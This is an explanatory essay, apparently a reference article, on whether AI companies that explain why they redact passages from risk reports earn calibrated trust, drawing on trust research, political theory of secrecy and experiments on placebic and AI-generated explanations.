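# Does explaining why information is withheld build calibrated trust in AI systems?

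## Calibrated trust and openness about what is withheld

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish safety reports, including risk reports that assess the catastrophic risks their models pose. The public version of a risk report often has passages removed. For example, a paragraph in a chapter on biological weapons may be blacked out, with only the footnote "public safety" to explain why. The reader cannot tell whether the paragraph supports or undermines the company's conclusion, and must decide how far to believe the rest of the report.

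A company practises meta-transparency when it discloses that it is withholding information, what kind of information it is, and why. Supporters expect this to build trust. But more trust is a gain only if the company deserves it, so the aim has to be calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how much reliance is merited.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people work with automatic machinery, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It treats reliance as behaviour, which trust guides but does not fully determine. An operator may trust an automatic system and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers instead consider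 trust a kind of reliance that leaves a person open to betrayal.

A reader who relies on a safety report might give the model confidential work or, as a voter, see no need for stricter rules. Surveys measure trust as an attitude, but misplaced trust causes harm through people's actions, so a finding about attitudes applies only partly to actions, and vice versa.

Trustworthiness is how far a system or company actually deserves to be relied on for a given matter. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treat it as wholly separate from trust, since people can trust a model that does not deserve it and fail to trust one that does. They also tie trustworthiness to a "contract", an explicit or implicit commitment that the model is capable of keeping. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) builds on this idea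 and calls the full set of such commitments a system's trustworthiness profile. A company may guard personal data well but be poor at measuring whether its model would help someone make a weapon, so its trustworthiness has to be judged separately for each matter.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when trustworthiness causes it. Their example of unwarranted trust is trusting a program because its interface is polished. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, but a good interface does not make the model's predictions more accurate. A user whose trust comes from the interface would trust the program just as much if someone quietly made the model worse. The researchers therefore propose measuring trust, changing how well the model performs, and measuring trust again. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

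A redaction footnote can fail that test just as the interface does. A company can print the words "public safety" just as easily whatever it has redacted. If readers would gain as much confidence from those words when the results are alarming as when they are reassuring, their confidence would not depend on the results.

Trust can be calibrated by luck without being warranted, although some writers use the two terms interchangeably. Someone who trusts a model because of its interface, when the model happens to be excellent, has the right amount of trust for the wrong reason. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. If the model gets worse and the person's trust doesn't fall, that trust is no longer calibrated.

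### The model, its maker and the report

A reader of a redacted safety report can separately trust or distrust the model, the company and the report. Trusting the model means expecting it to behave as described. Trusting the company means believing that it is competent and would admit to a serious fault. Trusting the report means believing that it is accurate and includes what matters to its conclusion.

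Trust in an AI system and trust in what its developer says about it can move in opposite directions. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may trust it for that work but doubt that its maker would disclose bad news. If an honest company accurately reports that its model is dangerous, a reader who believes the report should trust the company's reporting more and the model less.

Lee and See sort the information behind trust in a machine into performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Purpose corresponds to a person's motives, including any motive to lie. A company's stated reason for a redaction is mainly information about purpose. It helps readers judge the company's motives, and therefore its report, but gives no direct evidence about the model's performance. Because people commonly infer one kind of information from another, an explanation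 that makes a company seem responsible could also make its model seem safer, even without new facts about the model.

Trust can also be too general. Lee and See use "specificity" for how far trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular time. A reader with high specificity who found a gap in the chapter on biological weapons would be more cautious about that chapter, but not as cautious about the chapter on cyberattacks. The same reader would not assume that their judgment of last spring's model applies to its successor.

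### Why a rise in trust proves nothing

Lee and See define calibration as how closely a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Trusting a machine too much or too little can cause problems. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a study of explainable AI, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) therefore deny that higher trust is desirable in itself.

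Lee and See also describe "resolution", which is how precisely a person's trust separates more capable machines from less capable ones. A simple related measure is discrimination, the difference between how much people trust sound cases and how much they trust unsound ones.

An example with invented numbers shows why this difference matters. Two AI companies each publish a risk report with a passage blacked out, but only one has sound evidence for its conclusion. Readers cannot tell which one, so they give each company 60 points of trust out of 100. Someone who could see all the evidence would give the company with sound evidence 90 points and the other 20. Readers therefore undertrust the first company by 30 points and overtrust the second by 40, an average error of 35.

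| | Trust in the sound company (merits 90) | Trust in the unsound company (merits 20) | Average trust | Discrimination | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 35 |
| Explanation that lifts both | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 | 35 |
| Explanation that separates them | 80 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 15 |

An explanation that raises trust in both companies to 75 leaves the average error unchanged, because it brings readers 15 points closer to the truth about the sound company and moves them 15 points further from it about the unsound one. Discrimination is still zero, since readers trust both companies equally, but the explanation would look successful to anyone who measured trust alone. An explanation that moves trust to 80 for the sound company and 40 for the unsound one cuts the average error by more than half. Average trust stays at 60, so a survey that reported only the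 average would show no effect.

Whether a blanket rise in trust reduces error depends on the mix of companies. If nine companies in ten were sound, raising trust in every company from 60 to 75 would cut the average error from 31 points to 19. If only one in ten were sound, the same rise would increase the average error from 39 to 51. A general rise can therefore help when most companies deserve more trust than they get, but someone has to know that beforehand. Even when most companies are sound, readers end up more wrong about the one they most need to doubt.

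Good discrimination does not guarantee calibration either. Raising trust in two companies from 80 and 40 to 100 and 60 keeps the 40-point difference but increases the average error from 15 to 25, because readers then trust both companies too much.

The same limit applies to real polling figures, which are also levels. In September 2026, 24% of American adults had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74% had not so much or none, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Whether that low level of trust is too low depends on how much the companies deserve, which no opinion poll can measure. A single figure for all the leaders also doesn't show whether the public distinguishes careful leaders from careless ones.

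### Steps of openness

A redaction is a passage removed from a published document, whether or not the company marks and explains the gap. Companies can be more or less open about one, and the possibilities run roughly in this order:

1. Silence. The company takes the passage out and closes up the text, so readers do not know that anything is missing.
2. A marked gap. A black bar or the word "redacted" stands where the passage was. Readers learn that the company removed something, and perhaps how much.
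3. A labelled gap. The company adds a category, such as "public safety" or "trade secret".
4. A described gap. The company explains what kind of material it took out, what harm publication would do and how the material bears on the conclusion. It might write that it cut two pages on laboratory tasks where the model outdid specialists, and that those pages point towards higher risk.
5. A checked gap. An outside reviewer reads the full text and tells the public whether the reason holds up and whether the redaction is material, meaning that its content would change a reader's view of the report's conclusions.

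The footnote in the opening example stops at the third step, a two-word label that commits the company to very little. The fourth step, a description, is riskier for the company to falsify because it includes details that a leak, a later publication or an outside reviewer could contradict.

Describing withheld information can reveal part of what the company meant to protect. For example, naming the laboratory tasks on which a model does well would show a would-be attacker which tasks it could help with. A company may therefore have an honest reason to give only a label, and a short footnote is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

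At the fifth step, readers depend on the reviewer's word as well as the company's. Jacovi and colleagues list expert opinion as one way for people without expertise to gain trust in a system "by proxy". They treat the expert's trustworthiness as a separate question about trust between people. The steps can also happen out of order. For example, a reviewer might read the full text of a report whose public version shows no gaps.

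### Grounds for withholding

The reasons that companies give for a redaction usually belong to one of five types:

- Misuse hazard: the passage would help someone do harm. An example is the wording of a request that gets a model to explain how to make a toxin.
- Security: the passage would help someone attack the company or get round its safeguards, as a list of the blind spots in its monitoring system would.
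- Trade secrets: competitors would profit from the passage, for instance from details of the data and methods behind a model's training.
- Privacy: the passage would expose a person, such as a user whose conversation the company wanted to quote as a case of misuse.
- Law: a legal duty forbids publication. A government may have classified the results of a test on nuclear weapons knowledge.

A label often leaves the type of reason unclear. "Public safety" could mean a misuse hazard or a security risk, and a single passage can fall under more than one type. The types also differ in whom the secrecy protects. Withholding a toxin recipe protects the public, while withholding a training method protects the company's market position. A reader can think that protecting market position is a weaker reason for secrecy without accusing anyone of lying.

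A company can give a true reason for withholding a passage even when the passage is material to the report's conclusion. For example, the company has a good security reason not to publish the list of blind spots, since it would help an attacker. But the list may also be the best evidence that the safeguards are weaker than the report's conclusion suggests. A reader who believes the stated reason still can't tell from it whether the withheld evidence supports or weakens that conclusion.

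### The question in testable form

An explanation improves discrimination when it raises trust more in sound cases than in unsound ones. The measure is the rise in trust it causes in sound cases minus the rise it causes in unsound cases, with a fall counted as a negative rise. In the two-company example, the explanation that raises trust in both companies by 15 scores 15 − 15 = 0, while the one that raises trust in the sound company by 20 and lowers it in the unsound company by 20 scores 20 − (−20) = 40.

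To get such a score, a researcher needs sound and unsound cases, readers randomly assigned to see the explanation or not, and an independent way of knowing which cases are sound. The last is the hardest to get. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust. A positive gap beyond a set threshold means overtrust, and a negative one means undertrust. They stress that the chatbot observes neither quantity directly, and that the quality of the two estimates limits what the comparison can achieve. This is harder still for a risk report, because the evidence needed to judge whether the company's conclusion is sound may itself be redacted.

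The researcher also has to choose whether both companies print the same footnote or each writes its own explanation. If the footnotes are identical, readers can tell the companies apart only by other evidence that the footnote prompts them to weigh. If each company writes its own, the wording may also help, because a company with sound evidence may be able to give details that a company with unsound evidence could not give without lying. An explanation could therefore fail under the first arrangement and succeed under the second. Both arrangements test whether the explanation raises trust more where trust is merited.

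## The view that giving reasons for secrecy earns trust

Political theorists have long asked when the public should accept government secrecy. One influential answer is that a democracy can accept secrets if the public can debate the secrecy itself. Applied to AI, this implies that a company that explains why it removes material from its risk reports deserves more trust than one that removes it silently.

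The argument has four steps:

1. Some secrets are justified.
2. People can debate whether a secret is justified without learning what it is.
3. An organisation that submits its secrecy to that debate is more accountable.
4. A more accountable organisation merits more trust.

Supporters also claim that people in practice trust an organisation more when it gives reasons, and they cite experiments as evidence.

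### Why some secrets are justified

In her 1982 book *Secrets*, the philosopher Sissela Bok gives three reasons secrecy can be useful to a society. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) lists them as deliberation, surprise and confidentiality. Officials need room to consider a plan before the public reacts to a half-formed version of it. Some actions, such as a police raid on a criminal gang, work only if nobody expects them. Governments also hold personal information about innocent people.

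Bok's reasons show that a redaction can be legitimate, which hardly anyone disputes, but they don't establish whether a particular one is. Chinen examines a common argument for secrecy in intelligence work, the need to protect sources and methods, and finds that its strength varies from case to case. It is strong for a broken code, because an enemy who learns of the break can change the code. It is weaker for spy satellites, because amateur observers already track their paths and an army cannot hide large troop movements for long. Similarly, an AI company has a good reason to withhold a laboratory method that few people know, but a poor reason to withhold one printed in textbooks.

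### Debating a secret without revealing it

The political scientist Dennis Thompson, in his 1999 article *Democratic Secrecy*, starts from the dilemma that citizens need to know about policies to hold leaders accountable for them, but some policies fail if they become public. As Chinen explains, Thompson's main solution is "second-order publicity". Citizens and their representatives can debate whether officials should keep secrets of a given kind, and for how long, without citizens seeing the secret itself. Thompson considers a secret justified only if it promotes democratic discussion of a policy's merits and if people can deliberate about whether it does.

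The British government refused to release the Cabinet minutes on military action in Iraq. According to Universiteit Leiden's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), the government claimed that secrecy was necessary for effective Cabinet government, and the Attorney General set out the argument in a formal statement of reasons. Someone who has never seen the minutes can still dispute whether ministers need secrecy to argue frankly, or whether a decision about war is important enough to override that need.

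The idea has roots in Immanuel Kant's publicity test, which holds that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its guiding principle could not survive being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) stresses that the test is only negative, because a principle that passes may still be unjust for other reasons. A company that can openly state its rule for redactions has therefore met only a minimum standard.

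Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) adds a distinction between deep and shallow secrets, borrowed from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. If the public knows that an agency is withholding photographs of detainee abuse, but not what they show, the photographs are a shallow secret. If nobody outside the agency suspects that the photographs exist, they are a deep one. Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how early they learn it. Deep secrets free their keepers "of the burden of reason giving", because nobody knows to ask for a reason.

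An AI company that deletes a passage without marking the gap is keeping a deep secret. Marking the gap makes the secret shallower, and describing the missing material makes it shallower still. Pozen argues that most benefits of secrecy do not require depth. The justices of the US Supreme Court discuss cases in private, and their discussions still seem to work even though everyone knows about them. An attacker also learns very little from a black bar in a risk report, so a company rarely has a safety reason to hide that it removed something.

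This is a stronger argument for saying that information is withheld than for explaining why, since the details in an explanation can also help attackers. Pozen describes how intelligence services piece together harmless-looking facts to infer a secret, and he accepts that making a secret shallower can increase the risks as well as the rewards.

Thompson also concedes that second-order publicity fails when even a general discussion would ruin the policy, or when the controversial feature is specific to one case, has irreversible effects and cannot be disclosed without undermining the policy. Freedom-of-information law has a similar problem, because an authority sometimes cannot explain why it is withholding a document without revealing its contents. In the United States it may then give a "Glomar response", which neither confirms nor denies that the document exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia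 of Philosophy suggests that the public can still debate the rule that permits such answers, as long as the list of acceptable grounds is public and procedural checks are in place. But that debate cannot settle whether an official applied the rule honestly in a particular case.

A general debate can also miss the secret that people would most object to. During the Second World War, Americans knew their government was keeping military secrets, and most would have expected it to, but they had no reason to expect it was running radiation experiments on people. Pozen uses this case to show that a secret can be deep even when it falls under a publicly known rule. The public might likewise agree that AI companies should withhold dangerous biological details, without suspecting that a passage withheld under that rule also describes a safeguard's failure.

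### Why a specific reason is a commitment

A reason can be debated in public only if it could turn out to be wrong, and a one-word label such as "security" hardly could. Suppose instead that a company writes that a missing page lists 12 gaps in its monitoring system, that an attacker could exploit them, and that engineers had closed all 12 by 1 June. A former employee, a court case or the company's own next report could show that there were 20 gaps, or that five were still open in July.

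An honest company takes on little extra risk by giving specific reasons, because they are true, while a dishonest one has to weigh the trust it gains now against what it would lose if someone exposed it. If, to use invented numbers, a false explanation gains 10 points of trust and exposure would lose 50, the expected loss exceeds the gain only when the chance of exposure is above one in five. Below that, honest and dishonest companies could both publish detailed explanations, and readers would learn little from the detail.

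Even a reason that runs to several pages can commit the people giving it to very little. Whether Cabinet government needs secrecy depends little on what ministers said about Iraq, so publishing the minutes later might embarrass the government but could hardly refute its reason for withholding them.

The American case for the same war was more specific. Relying partly on classified information, the Bush administration argued that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction and was associated with the terrorists who had attacked the United States. Chinen notes that both claims proved untrue. The claims were reasons for a war, not for secrecy, but they were specific enough for critics to hold the government to them, although by then the invasion had already taken place. An AI company's explanation for withholding information might likewise prove false only after customers and regulators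 had relied on the report for a year.

### Whether debate brings accountability

Thompson and the political scientist Amy Gutmann argue in a 1996 book, which Pozen discusses, that people who know a secret exists can at least challenge those who keep it. When the secret is deep, they write, citizens are entirely at the mercy of its keepers. Pozen also expects deep secrecy to produce worse decisions, because a small, like-minded group hears no objections, overlooks facts and becomes more sure of its existing opinions.

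Supporters can also argue that giving reasons makes an organisation more trustworthy, as well as making it look so. An employee who has to write down a reason for each redaction may discover that there is no reason for some of them. If that happens often, readers would be right to trust an organisation more when it explains itself, even before anyone checks the explanations.

But a challenge brings accountability only if someone has the power to act on it. Pozen's proposed reforms for the US government rely heavily on Congress. Presidents would have to report the types of activity they had undertaken and the legal grounds for them, and members of Congress could see sensitive details that the public could not. An official who failed to report would be breaking the law. Thompson suggests that when the public cannot debate a secret directly, trusted representatives could review it in private,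 or the public could debate it in general terms. He admits that neither approach usually provides adequate accountability.

AI companies fit this model less well than governments do. In *Why states have no right to privacy*, Mokrosinska (2018) distinguishes secrecy from privacy. Citizens can legitimately demand oversight of what their government keeps secret, because it is accountable to them, but such demands have less force against private information. Mokrosinska accepts that groups may have a right to privacy but denies that governments and parliaments can use one against citizens. A company can claim to be a private group, even though its models may affect people who never chose to deal with it and cannot vote out its directors. Unless a law makes the company justify its redactions, or someone independent examines them, it can publish a reason without answering any objections to it.

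Even real accountability justifies only somewhat more trust in a company's reporting, other things being equal. A company that has to answer for its redactions probably reports more honestly than it otherwise would, but it may still be less honest than a rival that explains nothing. Accountability for redactions also gives no direct reason to trust the model.

### Experiments on reasons and acceptance

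Much of the evidence that supporters cite comes from research on perceived legitimacy, meaning how far people see a decision as rightful and worth accepting. In 2014 the political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues published an experiment about a school that adopts new rules of conduct. Some participants read the reasons for the rules (rationale transparency), and others read about the deliberations that led to them (process transparency). *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the reasons made people more willing to accept the decision, while the account of the deliberations did not. The paper also cites experiments by de Fine Licht in which transparency lowered perceived legitimacy, especially on contested topics.

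In a 2020 article, Karl de Fine Licht and Jenny de Fine Licht extended the idea to public decisions made with AI. They argue that a limited form of transparency, centred on justifying decisions, could be enough for people to see those decisions as legitimate, without the harms of full disclosure. Their argument is close to the case for explaining redactions, but it is theoretical and adds no new experiment to the school study.

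Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues ran a larger test with 1,546 Dutch adults, chosen to match the population by age, sex and education. Each person read a short description of one of three regulators, for financial markets, health care or education. A control group read nothing else. Everyone else also read that the regulator had caught an organisation breaking the rules, given it a second chance and later imposed a sanction. One group read only this. A second also read about the process behind the sanction, such as hearings, a third read the reason for it, which was to protect vulnerable customers, clients or pupils, and a fourth read both. All participants then answered nine questions about their trust in the regulator.

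People who read about the decision trusted the regulator more than the control group did, but the effect was small. The researchers report a partial eta-squared of 0.020, which means that differences between the five texts accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust, leaving aside differences between regulators. The corresponding figures for each regulator can be worked out from the published test statistics:

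| Regulator | Variation in trust accounted for by the texts | Did giving the reason work better than the other decision texts? |
|---|---|---|
| Financial markets | 1.3%, not statistically significant | No |
| Health care | 3.1% | No |
| Education | 4.5% | Yes |
| All three together | 2.0% | No |

Across the whole sample, giving the reason had no detectable advantage over the other ways of describing the decision (p = 0.547). An advantage appeared only for the education regulator (p = 0.016), where giving the reason accounted for about 1% of the variation in trust. Testing three regulators separately made a chance finding more likely, and this result is only just significant after correcting for that. However, one of the comparison groups also read the reason, along with the process, so the test may understate the effect of giving reasons.

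The researchers suggest that reasons mattered more in the education case because people were more sceptical of the decision. Participants were less inclined to support a heavy fine for a school, so they may have looked harder at the justification. If that is right, it strengthens the case for giving reasons for secrecy, since readers of a redacted risk report are often sceptical too. But the researchers offered this explanation after seeing the results, and nobody has tested it on redacted reports.

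The overall rise in trust is also hard to interpret. The control group read about no decision, while the other groups read about a regulator that was patient and then punished an offender, and they may have trusted it more because they liked what it did. The three regulators paid for the data collection, some of the researchers worked for them, and senior inspectors corrected the texts to make them realistic. This does not invalidate the results, but it helps explain why every regulator in the study behaves sensibly. The study is only indirectly relevant to reasons for secrecy, because it is about reasons for decisions and no group read that a regulator was withholding something, unlike participants in experiments on redactions.

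Michael Slepian, who studies the psychology of secrets at Columbia University, comes closer to the question. He says that when people understand why secrets are kept from them at work, "we see benefits". Columbia Business School presents this advice as following from three studies by Slepian, Ke Michael Mai and Yating Wang. In two of them, participants did a simulated work task under a supervisor who either withheld information or communicated openly. The third followed 364 employees and their 77 supervisors at a marketing consultancy. Employees who felt their leaders were keeping secrets could see it as a breach of trust, and became less willing to do more than their job required. The reaction was worse among people who tend to distrust others.

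These comparisons show the harm that secrecy can do, but they do not show whether an explanation repairs it. To test that, a study would need to include a supervisor who withholds the same information and says why. Slepian's advice may well be right, but it comes without a figure for the benefit of explaining, and the studies, as Columbia describes them, did not isolate that benefit.

### Acceptance without calibration

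The main objection to this evidence is that people can accept a decision without judging it correctly. None of these experiments varied whether the decision deserved acceptance. The Dutch participants, for example, never read about a regulator that fined a school out of spite and then said it was protecting pupils. If reasons had raised trust just as much in that case, they would have made people easier to persuade without making them better judges. At best, these studies show how much reasons raise trust in sound decisions. A test of whether reasons help people tell sound decisions from unsound ones would also have to measure trust in the unsound ones.

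*Transparency and Trust in Government* (Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, 2016) reports an online experiment with 570 people that has the same limitation, because participants saw only fairly positive information about the government. Clear and timely information made the government seem more benevolent only to people who knew little about it and tended to distrust it. People who said they knew a lot did not change their opinion at all. All participants were judging the same government, so the differences came from the readers. Those whose opinion did not change may have been well calibrated already or merely stubborn, and the experiment does not show which.

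Supporters can reply that their argument concerns trust built over time, not first impressions. Giving a reason commits a company to a claim that outsiders can check over several years against leaks, later reports and reviewers' findings. This is how they learn which companies are honest. A ten-minute survey in which every reason is sincere and nobody can check anything leaves out the process that would separate honest organisations from dishonest ones. On this view, the experiments test only whether honest organisations lose trust by explaining themselves, and in the Dutch study, at least, they did not.

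Supporters can also argue that silence causes undeserved distrust. Slepian's work suggests that some employees suspect hostility even when their leaders have good reasons for secrecy. If an explanation removes that suspicion, it brings trust closer to what the leaders deserve. But like any general rise in trust, this helps overall only when most of the people keeping secrets are honest.

The reply about time is the better of the two, but it makes the view harder to prove. If explanations earn trust by holding up when checked, the evidence has to come from cases where someone later checked them. The reply also implies that an explanation should earn little extra trust when a company first publishes it, unless readers have good reason to think someone will be able to check it.

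## The view that reasons for secrecy buy unearned confidence

Critics of meta-transparency think that companies gain unearned confidence by giving reasons for secrecy. A reason may deserve little extra trust until someone checks it, but readers may trust it before then. These critics think a footnote such as "public safety" makes a risk report look more responsible on the day it comes out, whatever the redactions hide.

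Critics argue that readers can't check a company's reason for redacting a report. To find out whether a paragraph would help someone make a toxin, a reader would have to read it, and the redaction prevents that. An honest company and a dishonest one can therefore give the same explanation, so it carries little information. That would do no harm if readers ignored it, but critics also claim that people respond to the form of a reason even when it has no content. If so, the explanation raises trust whether or not the report deserves it, and readers are no better at telling sound reports from unsound ones.

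### What a reader can check

The premise about checking is too broad because, as Thompson argues, the public can debate some reasons in general terms. A journalist can also count redactions and find that one company blacks out far more than a rival under the same label. But neither approach shows whether the label fits a particular passage, or whether that passage counts against the report's conclusion.

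A company with a sound safety conclusion and one with an unsound conclusion can give the same reason for secrecy, even if neither lies. Suppose two companies test whether their models can guide a novice through making a toxin. One model fails at every stage, while the other succeeds at most of them. Both companies conclude that the risk is low and truthfully say they are withholding the details to protect the public. If that explanation makes readers more confident, they will become more confident in the second company's unsound conclusion as well as the first company's sound one.

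A dishonest company that could copy an honest company's reason for secrecy may still choose not to, so how much a reader should infer from a stated reason depends on how often dishonest companies give false ones. The claim about psychology is easier to test.

### The photocopier experiment

For *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Langer, Blank and Chanowitz approached 120 people about to use a copying machine at a New York university and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard either a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". Researchers call the empty kind a placebic explanation because it has the form of a reason but gives no information. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

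| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to a small favour | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Agreed to a large favour | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people comply out of habit when they hear something that sounds like a reason, unless the request is demanding enough to make them think.

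These groups were very small: for small favours, the difference between no reason and an empty reason amounts to five people. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) combined the small and large favours and found that the empty reason raised compliance from 37.5% to 50%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. An effect that uncertain may not replicate. The result for small favours alone is statistically significant, but Gelman warns that with so many possible comparisons, one could easily reach significance by chance. Langer and colleagues describe the comparison as planned, which partly addresses that concern.

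*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985), a partial replication, went against Langer and colleagues. It reports three further studies at copying machines, with 82, 42 and 96 people. In the first, people complied less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the reason was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the content. The other two studies did not reproduce the original result, although the wording of the requests was not identical. In a published reply, which Gelman quotes, Langer and colleagues said that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". That is a more modest claim than the popular version, in which any sentence containing "because" is enough to get people to comply.

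The experiment also measured whether people granted a favour, which is different from believing a claim. Someone may let a stranger go first out of politeness, without thinking the stranger's reason is good.

### Empty explanations from software

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, using an app that recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten saw fuller accounts of how the app calculated calories and nutritional values, and with what certainty.

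Two of the ten people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of those who saw empty explanations and all ten of those who saw full ones. Nobody in the first group chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

Ten people per group is far too few to show that empty and full explanations work equally well, though it is enough to suggest that an empty explanation can affect at least what people say. When four people out of ten choose the salad, the share in a larger population could plausibly be from about 12% to 74%, so one kind of explanation could be several times as persuasive as the other. The researchers ran no significance tests, and all the participants had a background in information technology.

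The app was also a mock-up with no algorithm behind it, so even the "real" explanations described calculations that nobody had run, and the people who read them had no way to find out. This situation is closer to the critics' worry about redactions than the study's intended comparison is.

Later studies disagree about whether empty explanations from a machine have any effect. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reviews several. In one, by Bingjie Liu, empty explanations raised trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had. In another, they made human content moderators seem less biased but did not change how biased AI moderators seemed. If this pattern holds generally, it strengthens the critics' case, because people at a company write the footnote on a redaction.

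### Plausible, useful and true explanations

Other experiments suggest that the content of an explanation does affect people, though not always in a way that helps them. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students a program that labelled photographs as cats or dogs. Some students also saw highlighted areas that supposedly explained each label. The highlights covered eyes, ears and snouts in one version, and background or indistinct patches of fur in another. The program was right 95% of the time for some students and 70% for others.

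Students who saw the senseless highlights underestimated the program's accuracy, whether it was high or low. Sensible highlights did not raise estimates above those of students who saw no explanation. A bad explanation can therefore be worse than none, which contradicts the claim that any reason increases confidence. But the students were judging whether the highlights made sense to a human, and the researchers point out that a program might use the grass in the background to reach its answer. A truthful explanation could therefore lower trust because it sounds odd, while an invented one that sounds sensible would not. The students could at least see when a highlight missed the dog, but readers of a redacted text cannot check whether the reason fits the hidden material.

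*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations that were plausible but unrelated to how the system worked. Eighty people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then saw the predictions of a supposed AI that was right only half the time. Half of them also read explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, which the AI supposedly had no data on, but no participant remarked on this. Among the 31 people who completed the trust questionnaire, those who had read explanations reported slightly more trust. However, seven of the 40 people with explanations ever switched to the AI's answer, compared with ten of the 40 without. None of these differences was statistically significant, but they are a reason not to assume that a rise in stated trust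 changes how people act.

A chess experiment shows more clearly that what people say about explanations can differ from what they gain from them. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) gave online workers practice puzzles with advice from an AI assistant, then tested them without it. Useful explanations named the tactic, for example "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." An empty one might be "This move is the most advantageous." People given useful explanations scored higher on the test than those given empty ones, but were no more satisfied. *Beyond Satisfaction* reports the same outcome from its Social Security experiment, in which 189 people chose when retirees should claim benefits.

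These results support the critics' suspicion that people can't easily rate how informative an explanation is, but they give less support to the claim that an empty reason wins people over. In the chess study, people who received empty explanations were no more satisfied than those who received none, and neither study's ratings measured trust in an organisation.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran the most relevant experiment on whether people can tell an AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. They showed 125 high-school graduates hard science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong, and asked which answers were correct. Most participants could not solve the problems themselves. The experiment compared several kinds of explanation, with 25 people in each group.

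| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues describe the one-sided arguments as persuasive but not informative, because they made people accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. But acceptance rose by 13.6 points for right answers and 3.8 for wrong ones, so people also got better at telling them apart. By the same measure, the model's full reasoning did as well as the two-sided explanation, although the researchers say that only the two-sided explanation genuinely helped people tell right from wrong. The improvements are also uncertain, because each percentage is based on about 100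 judgments. This makes the standard error roughly 10 points for a change in the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers.

Even a self-serving explanation can therefore help if it contains reasoning that readers can evaluate, because a weak argument for a wrong answer may have a visible flaw. A reason for secrecy such as "public safety" gives them no reasoning to check. A company that described the withheld evidence for and against its conclusion would come closer to the two-sided explanation, although readers would still have to trust its summary.

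The experiments suggest that empty reasons sometimes raise confidence, but do not establish that they do so reliably. They also suggest that people often fail to notice how little these reasons contain. The critics still have a case, because any confidence a bare label creates is unconnected to the hidden evidence.

### When content matters

High stakes may make people pay more attention. In the photocopier experiment, a real reason persuaded more people than an empty one only when the favour was large, and even then the difference was not statistically significant. Eiband and colleagues chose a low-risk task and suggested testing high-risk ones, such as medical decisions. A casual reader of a risk report has little to lose by accepting a footnote, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the model has more reason to ask what the footnote means and may be able to demand an answer before it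 signs a contract.

Expertise helps people evaluate an explanation, but it also makes them need it less. Among the people in Palod and colleagues' study who saw a one-sided argument, those who said they knew the solution judged the AI's answer correctly 77% of the time, while those who said they could not solve the problem did so 51% of the time, which is about chance. But people who said they knew the solution did just as well, at 80%, when they saw only the answer. Experts may also want different things from an explanation. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), they tended to value technical detail and indicators of reliability, while novices preferred stories and examples. A toxicologist can judge whether a type of information is dangerous, but is no more able than anyone else to evaluate the specific text that has been redacted.

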